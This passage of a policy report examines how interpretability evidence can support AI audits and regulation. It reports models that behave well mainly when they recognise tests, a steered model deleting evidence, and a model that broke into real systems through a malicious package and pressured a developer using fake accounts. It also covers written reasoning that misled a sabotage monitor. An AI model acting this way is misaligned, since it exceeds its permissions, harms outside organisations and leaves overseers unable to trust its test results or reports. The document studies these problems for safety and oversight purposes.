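| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often than this, on about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the research sabotage prompts. The early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression than the final model and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that training had improved the model's conduct partly by making it more alert to tests and partly in ways unrelated to tests.

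The researchers also tried suppression in 50 longer conversations, in which another AI model played the auditor and improvised the scenario. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed mines whose toxic runoff was poisoning villages downstream. The unaltered model called the situation a test and refused to take part. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it treated the poisonings as an acceptable trade-off and kept production going. Suppression generally made the model go along more readily with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but did not make it start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

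The random features are an important control because they show that not every disturbance of this strength makes the model misbehave. They do not establish what the suppression did. Their strength matched that of the autoencoder features but not that of the four directions made from sentences, which varied in strength. The researchers also adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect that did not garble the text, and the 8 to 9 percent figure is the highest of 14 attempts.

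The directions may also represent more than being in a test, such as something like ethical behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since neither the sentences nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. But the feature for fake or suspicious content also makes the model more likely to write "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing in general, so that it would misbehave more even if it still recognised the test.

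In the file-deletion scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. The steered model deleted it without writing any reasoning about doing so, which is unusual for an unsteered model that misbehaves. Anthropic concedes that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. But if the steering suppressed the model's recognition of the test as intended, that recognition had helped to keep the unaltered model honest, even though it never appeared in the text.

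The researchers then checked whether these features matter when nobody interferes with them. They collected 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and tried to predict from four of the features which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Whatever the features represent, they account for a small part of the difference between good and bad responses.

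Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It released the model anyway, under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which it chose mainly because of the model's capabilities. It described the model as very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released" and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. The experiment supports the second premise. A regulator with only the honeypot results would have seen a score of zero out of 100, and the suppression results are a reason not to rely on that score alone.

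### Later Claude models

Suppression experiments depend on researchers guessing in advance which directions matter. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it also had a tool that could detect from the activations, without such a guess, that the model recognised a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers corroborated their findings with other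 methods. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also covers evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment.

*Evaluation Awareness* summarises online part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the next model in the series. It reports that the model recognised it was being tested in about 29 percent of audit scenarios, as measured from its internals. The summary treats the model's behaviour in the other 71 percent as a more reliable guide, which follows only if the method rarely misses such recognition.

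Suppression had different effects in different models. In Mythos Preview, it increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were more worrying. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, suppression raised deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, even though fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned a test. Counting those mentions alone would therefore have given an evaluator no reason for concern.

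Anthropic released Opus 4.7 before it had fully resolved this finding. It had asked Mythos Preview to review a late draft of the alignment assessment, and it broadly agreed with the review's points that the assessment had been put together under time pressure and that questions about evaluation awareness were still open. This case is relevant to regulators who hope that white-box evidence will hold back releases, because Anthropic found and published a warning sign and still released the model.

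Part of the reason may be that each assessment compared the new model with older ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both behaved better with their recognition of tests suppressed than some older models did unaltered, which was the reassuring finding in each assessment. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so misbehaving less often than its predecessor does not by itself make it safer overall. Nobody has yet said what rate of misconduct under suppression would be too high to release a model.

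Examining a model's internals can also change how evaluators understand misconduct they have already seen. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it is aware of crossing a line as it does so. A behavioural test would reveal the actions, but not whether the model knew they were wrong. Whether it knew affects the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstands the rules but would do less for one that understands them and breaks them anyway.

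### Finding a planted flaw

These findings don't show how good the tools are, because nobody knows the right answer for a commercial model. To measure that, researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether investigators can find it. In the exercise that Amodei describes, several teams found the flaw, but his account does not separate what the interpretability tools contributed from what a team could have found by questioning the model.

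Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared AI agents with different tools on an automated benchmark, where the agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders did better than those with the baseline tools. Some succeeded even without the model's training data. This matters because training data can reveal the misalignment, and an outside auditor would often not have access to it.

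This is better evidence for the second premise than any system card, because researchers can check the investigators' findings against a known flaw. However, it comes from the team that built the tool, and the investigators knew there was a flaw to find, which auditors of a real model don't know. A flaw trained in on purpose may also be more distinct than one that emerges by accident, which may appear only occasionally and across many situations.

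### Explaining incidents after the event

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

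Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for the attack. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now attributes the attack to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

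Most of the support for the new explanation came from experiments on behaviour. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1 percent during the incident. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the attack, with stronger signs that the target was real. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, but in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

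The researchers then compared the model's words with its activations. The model called its environment simulated at 234 points in the transcript, and at 44 of these the natural language autoencoder produced a description in which the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It picked up words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

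Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model had unexpressed doubts. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and its 44 descriptions would be stronger evidence if we also knew how often it gives the same description when the environment really is a simulation. The autoencoder also described 4 percent of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalising. But in these answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, so the descriptions may just summarise the text.

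Evidence from the model's internals supported an explanation that the behavioural experiments had already made likely. The investigation did not find a root cause in training. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is odd, because the investigation had to correct a mistake based on written reasoning. The same reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which checks chains of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. But the company's filters against dangerous cyber activity would have blocked the attack.

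Researchers may learn more from a model's internals when its behaviour cannot settle a dispute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident with Mythos 5 in August 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

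Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI attack leaves the same question open. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do to a real company. A test that could show this would need real victims, which rules out an equivalent of the road testing that caught Volkswagen. Researchers could instead suppress the newer models' recognition of the test, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see how much of the improvement remains.

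### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A regulator learns much less from a clean audit than from one that finds something. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit detects 60 percent of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the sound models.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed models | 60 | 40 |
| 900 sound models | 45 | 855 |

An alarm raises the chance that a model is flawed from 10 percent to 57 percent (60 of 105) and gives investigators a place to look. They can then design further tests to separate the 60 flawed models from the 45 sound ones. A clean result lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent (40 of 895) and gives investigators nothing to follow up. It would lower the chance much further only if the audit missed very few flaws. Researchers can check this by planting flaws in models, but only for flaws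 like the ones they plant.

A small sample also limits how much reassurance a clean result can give. If a model misbehaved on 3 percent of prompts like Anthropic's honeypots, it would still pass a test of 100 such prompts about one time in 20. The same model would misbehave about 30,000 times in a million similar situations in use.

Most white-box methods also share a weakness with behavioural tests. A model has activations only while it processes an input, so researchers who read activations during a test learn about the situations in that test. If nothing in the test triggers a bad disposition, the activations may show no sign of it. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits found milder forms of the same behaviour but gave no warning of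 misalignment this severe.

The Sonnet 4.5 system card acknowledges this limit, saying that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world. The verdict that Sonnet 4.5 is among the most trustworthy systems yet released is harder to justify from the evidence. The tests support the narrower claim that it behaved better than its predecessors in the scenarios Anthropic tried, with and without suppression. They do not show that it has no hidden disposition to misbehave, but the public is likely to take "trustworthy" to mean something close to that.

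The incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises carried more weight in its later risk estimates. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty following those incidents.

### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers who understood everything in a model's weights could, in principle, find a disposition that no test had triggered. That complete understanding was the field's great ambition, but two of the leading laboratories have now moved away from it. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of a good outcome from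 artificial general intelligence. They want to work on problems where their skills give them an advantage, and to measure progress by results.

Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made this change because, over the past year, models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and their written reasoning is becoming less useful as a check. The team now concentrates on catching misalignment that models do not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It has kept some basic research on how models think and generalise.

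Laboratories are now putting more effort into detecting faults and less into understanding models completely. This makes sense for a laboratory that needs to catch faults this year, but it is less helpful to a regulator who hopes one day to certify that a model has none, because such a certificate would need complete understanding. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 fits the new priorities, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do about the problems that remain.

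Not everyone thinks full understanding is so far off. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on single neurons too early. Researchers came to believe in superposition partly because of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this mainly to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

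Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers could study a model directly, without sparse autoencoders, which have done poorly against random baselines. But even if they knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to explain how the neurons together produce a behaviour, and circuit findings are unstable even in small models. One way to test the idea would be to plant flaws in some models but not others, and see whether investigators who haven't been told which are which can both find the flaws and recognise the sound models.

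## Who can check evidence about a model's internals

Almost everything the public knows about the internals of Claude models comes from Anthropic, which built the models, designed the experiments and decided what to publish. A regulator cannot rely on such findings unless someone outside the company can check them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against set standards, and distinguishes it from transparency and explainability. A developer could publish a detailed and correct account of a model's internals and still leave outsiders no way to test it. Companies' own audits don't solve this problem, because outsiders do not regard them as independent and rarely see the results.

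### What each level of access makes testable

Suppose an outside team wants to check Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's recognition of tests led to some misaligned actions. With queries alone, the team could confirm that the unaltered model behaves well on the honeypot prompts and often mentions a test. If the team could also read the activations, it could check whether the model represents the prompts as tests. To repeat the suppression and see whether the misaligned actions appear, the team would need to alter the activations during a run.

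Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access to a model into four levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words, and white-box access covers everything. "De facto white-box" access lets outsiders run any computation on a model without copying its weights, which is close to what Bau and colleagues asked the US government to arrange.

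Evaluators with grey-box access may also get gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a number inside the model changed slightly. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using gradients to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave unexpectedly) and to check whether a model's decisions depend heavily on sensitive attributes. For example, an auditor could use them to challenge a lender's claim that its model ignores an applicant's age.

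| Access | A claim an outsider could test | What the outsider still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | "The model refuses requests of this kind" | Whether it refuses because it recognises a test |
| Reading activations | "The model represents this prompt as a test" | Whether this affects what it does |
| Altering activations, computing gradients | "Suppressing this direction does not increase misconduct" | Whether parts of the model that the developer keeps closed matter too |
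| Any computation on the weights | "This circuit produces the behaviour" | How training produced the circuit |
| Training records | "Training did not reward power-seeking" | Whether the model became power-seeking anyway |

A copy of the weights allows few tests that aren't also possible with de facto white-box access. But the developer can't watch tests run on the copy or end them early, and other teams can repeat them years later.

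Some questions about a model can be answered from its training records but not from its weights. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its training gave the model no significant incentive to develop dangerous goals. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks on which the model practises, for rewards that might encourage power-seeking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them, which nobody could have discovered by studying the finished model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, learned of the failure from Anthropic in private correspondence, along with the reassuring result of a basic human review.

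### The case against relying on queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in a 2024 conference paper, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, that auditors need deeper access because those who can only query a model miss information they need to test a developer's claims. Tlaie and Farrell say that such evaluations mostly amount to asking a machine whether it is safe. They point out that EU law already allows deeper inspection of other products. Auditors of very large online platforms get access to source code and relevant data, and outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data.

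If a developer supports a safety claim with evidence from a model's internals, an outsider needs access to the same internals to check whether the evidence is sound. This is a narrower and better argument for access than Tlaie and Farrell's suggestion that inspecting internals reveals harmful capabilities "independent of deployment". Their suggestion goes too far because white-box evaluators, like anyone who tests behaviour, still have to choose the right inputs.

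Even then, a failed check can be hard to interpret. Equally defensible analyses can produce different circuits, so an outside team that finds a different circuit has not shown that the developer was wrong. The team would do better to rerun the developer's analysis first, which would expose bugs, and then vary the settings to see whether the finding holds. It needs the developer's code, prompts and unsuccessful attempts to do this, as well as the model. For example, readers can discount the highest misconduct rate for Sonnet 4.5 only because Anthropic reported results for every direction it tried.

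### Theft, secrets and scarce experts

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft and manipulation, including by states. Training records can contain methods that competitors would like to copy. Evaluations at this depth also require computing power, engineers and people who know how to study a large model's internals, who are hard to hire. The UK's AI Security Institute recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly by paying far more than the government normally does.

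Technical measures can reduce the risk of theft. An evaluator can work remotely through a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides data from the machine's other users. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any single item in the data. Contracts can also require evaluators to keep information secret. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but in 2025 they considered this unfeasible.

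Each of these measures weakens the check. Noise that protects a developer's data can also hide a small effect, such as misconduct on 1 percent of prompts. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises depend on its staff and software. A secrecy agreement may stop them from publishing the evidence others would need to check their work.

Experts are scarce partly because there is too little demand for them. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that broad outside review of its risk reports was not feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

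### What the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The terms for evaluators are in two appendices to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online.

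Appendix 3.4 requires the provider to give all evaluation teams, including its own, adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought. Where appropriate, teams should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, since refusals of dangerous requests may obscure what the model can do. The provider must also supply relevant information about the model and its training data, and enough computing power, engineering support and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

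The words "as appropriate" leave the provider to make the first judgement about how much access to give, and under the Code it should take into account the security risks of deeper access. It could offer only queries and say that the chosen tests needed nothing more. An evaluator who wants to check a claim about activations has a strong case for seeing them, but neither appendix names anyone who would settle the dispute. Weights are not on the list, unless they count as "other technical details".

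Appendix 3.5 also requires providers to bring in qualified independent external evaluators, with the same access, information and time. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, keep their own systems secure and agree to protect confidential information. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep the tests secret from the people who train the next model. Neither appendix gives evaluators a right to publish.

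A provider can skip external evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, so a provider's most capable new model will rarely qualify. The second is when the provider searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider can therefore go without any outside check because experts are scarce, and they are likely to be scarcest for evaluations of internals.

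The European Commission is still deciding who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) described a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator would be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

### The AI Office's own powers

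Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) summarises the Office's main powers: it can demand documentation (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

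The Office began by asking for documents. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. There appear to be no public reports yet of an evaluation under Article 92 or of measures under Article 93, so it is unclear how far the Office would go in examining a model's internals, or whether it has the staff to do so. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

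Martino Lena considers access necessary but thinks it does not show the Office the judgements behind a provider's results. In capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating what the model can do but avoids missing a dangerous ability. Audits of internals involve similar choices, and an inspector with access to every activation would still have to decide how much misconduct under suppression is too much.

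### What outside reviewers have been able to check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented attempts at outside checking. A risk report gives the developer's overall judgement of the dangers its models pose. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for the review.

For the report on Opus 4.6, METR read five passages left out of the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being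 tested.

METR also questioned a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic revised its report after METR's first review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

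This shows that an outsider can find weak reasoning and get a developer to correct it. But the evidence METR lists for this review includes no weights or activations. Anthropic's case rested partly on interpretability findings. METR could judge whether the conclusions followed from the reported findings, but could not rerun the experiments to check them. Anthropic could also veto publication.

METR got better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment in February and March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and could not veto the public report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.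 It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

Other evaluations are much shallower. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had query access for 10 business days, half the period the Code gives as an example, and Anthropic could edit the summary. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on query access and some information from Anthropic, and referred readers to a separate assessment that used far more internal evidence.

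METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what can happen when an outside evaluator gets more access. METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, say whether they mattered, and disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risks were low, as Anthropic said, but that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR disagreed, but they have to trust METR about much of the evidence because they can't check it themselves.

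Most of this access is voluntary. Williams and Freund explain that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's policy required outside review of a risk report only if the report was significantly redacted and covered a model above a very high capability threshold. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's.

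Other companies made similar pledges that month, September 2026. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have protection from retaliation and the same access that senior employees have when they assess risks, and for redactions to be narrow and time-limited. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This approach would suit findings about a model's internals, which are easiest to check when the developer states exactly what it changed and what happened.

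In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The EU has also not settled what embedded evaluators should see, what they may publish or how their reports should mark redactions. The European Commission raises these questions in its *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027.

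Outsiders depend more on an evaluator's independence when they can see less of the evidence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their staff and funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the Forum's independence standard overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access. Such ties don't make any particular finding false. METR's own account of its joint assessment supports the concern about access, and a regulator that guaranteed access by law could remove much of this pressure.

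### Having evidence and using it correctly

An independent evaluator with full access can still misread what it finds. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) starts from Casper and colleagues' case for access and examines what an auditor does with the evidence. The auditor in this experiment was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which read 60 passages from AI laws and policies and wrote structured reports on their obligations, rights and exceptions, citing evidence for each finding.

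Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and changed only the accompanying evidence. Some packages contained ordinary notes on the passage. Others contained internal evidence about how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, such as the labels of active sparse autoencoder features. In a control condition, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different case without telling it. The auditor wrote 600 reports across ten kinds of package. Human reviewers scored 240 of them, from four conditions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

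| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Notes and internal evidence | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited evidence from the wrong case almost as often as evidence from the right one (9.7 versus 10.1 times per report). It used 96 percent of the autoencoder labels when they belonged to another case and 93 percent when they belonged to the right one. Of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Their conclusions were mostly right because the auditor could still read the passage, but the evidence they cited was unrelated to the passage. Only 3 of the 39 warned that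 the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have approved many of these reports.

Yoo also used activation patching to look for where Gemma 2 2B distinguishes between kinds of obligation. The only effects were small, appeared at the last word of the prompt and depended on the prompt's layout. The auditor's reports, by contrast, cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" as if they supported specific legal findings.

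Both models are small and far behind current ones, so a stronger auditor might notice the mismatch more often. Internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task, because what a law requires depends only on the passage, not on how Gemma represents it. In an audit for hidden misalignment, the internals might be the main evidence. Notes and internal evidence together were the most useful, but they contained about 23 items, compared with 3 for the notes alone, so the advantage may come from the amount of material. Yoo did not test human auditors.

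The control is more useful to regulators than the scores. Before a regulator accepts audits of a model's internals, it could give the auditors some evidence packages from the wrong model or the wrong test and count how often they object. The regulator would need to know only which evidence belongs to which case, not how the model works. In an audit for hidden misalignment, where there is no passage to guide the conclusions, an auditor who didn't notice the mismatch could be wrong about the model as well as the evidence.

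## What a rule could require: methods, results or records

Even when outsiders can check a finding about a model's internals, a regulator has to tell developers in advance what evidence would be enough. Suppose a developer announces that its new chatbot does not deceive users. A rule could require the developer to use a named method, such as a probe for deception, or to reach a set result on a test. It could require the developer to keep records of its tests and disclose them, whatever they show. Or it could require adequate evidence for any claim the developer makes about deception, without requiring it to make one.

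| Type of rule | The developer complies if it | A deceptive chatbot could still pass because the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | runs the probe and files the output | chose easy conversations to run it on |
| Results | reaches the required score | trained the chatbot on similar tests |
| Records | files every relevant test it ran | avoided tests that might find deception |
| Substantiation | has evidence that fits its wording | swapped the claim for a vaguer one |

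Whatever a rule requires, someone has to define the claim being made. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This includes recognising a test and deliberately underperforming on it. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a chatbot that praises every user's business plan might count as deceptive even if it has no hidden aim. A developer that says its chatbot isn't deceptive might mean only that the chatbot has no such aim, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

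In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort safety claims by the evidence they need. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to set limits on bias or to show that a model has some capability, but not to show that it has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because a model that conceals a trait during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. They think ruling out hidden objectives or deception requires evidence from inside the model, which interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply alone. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem whether anyone can verify that a model lacks a specific harmful mechanism. If a rule required proof that a chatbot never deceives anyone, no developer could currently comply.

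### Requiring a method

A methods rule is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector only has to confirm that the developer followed the procedure. But the procedure can go out of date faster than a legislature can amend the law. In 2024, a legislator might reasonably have required developers to use sparse autoencoders. Two years later, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Under that rule, developers would still have to run sparse autoencoders and file the results, which readers might take as evidence of safety.

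A rule that names the method also leaves most of the important choices to the developer, including which examples of deception to train the probe on, which part of the model it reads and which conversations to run it on. A probe trained on outright lies may not react when the chatbot leaves out a cancellation fee.

A legislature could instead require a complete audit of the mechanisms behind a behaviour. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) argues that such an audit must meet eight requirements. Under these requirements, experts in the model's field of use define the safety property, and technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits. The experts then receive an explanation in their own terms, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour it covers. If someone corrects a fault, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check its side effects.

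For the chatbot, consumer-protection specialists might first decide that omitting a cancellation fee counts as deception. The auditors would then look for what causes the model to omit it, and might report that their explanation accounts for 70 percent of the omissions. After the developer retrained the model, they would check whether the omissions had returned, for instance in another language.

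According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot locate circuits automatically at scale or translate them faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. These two steps connect the audit to the regulator's question, so meeting the other six requirements can't make up for failing these two. The paper also warns of interpretability illusions and of models that evade the audit.

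AI systems can take over some of the work of explaining features, but someone then has to check their explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that auditors give human experts a random share of the explanations to review, for example 5 percent, along with explanations flagged by automated checks. The experts would not know which were which. Auditors would also plant features designed to mislead the explaining system and see whether they did.

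For a model with 30 million features, reviewing 5 percent would mean checking 1.5 million. A random sample of about 2,000 would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within roughly two percentage points, however many features the model has. But it would probably miss a handful of features on which deception depends, so auditors would have to select and check deception-related features separately.

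A regulator could require controls rather than a particular tool. For example, any developer that submits a probe as evidence would also have to show that the same analysis finds nothing in a network with random weights and detects a tendency to deceive that has been planted in a model. This requirement would still make sense if a better tool replaced probes.

### Requiring a result

A results rule lets the developer choose how to build the model but sets a score it has to reach. Seth and Sankarapu propose a detailed version, as a voluntary pilot. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which a verifier must be able to test on examples that the verifier controls. In their example, the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides its ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three pieces of internal evidence:

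- a probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt is one the model should refuse
- a patching experiment that identifies components on which the refusals depend
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training

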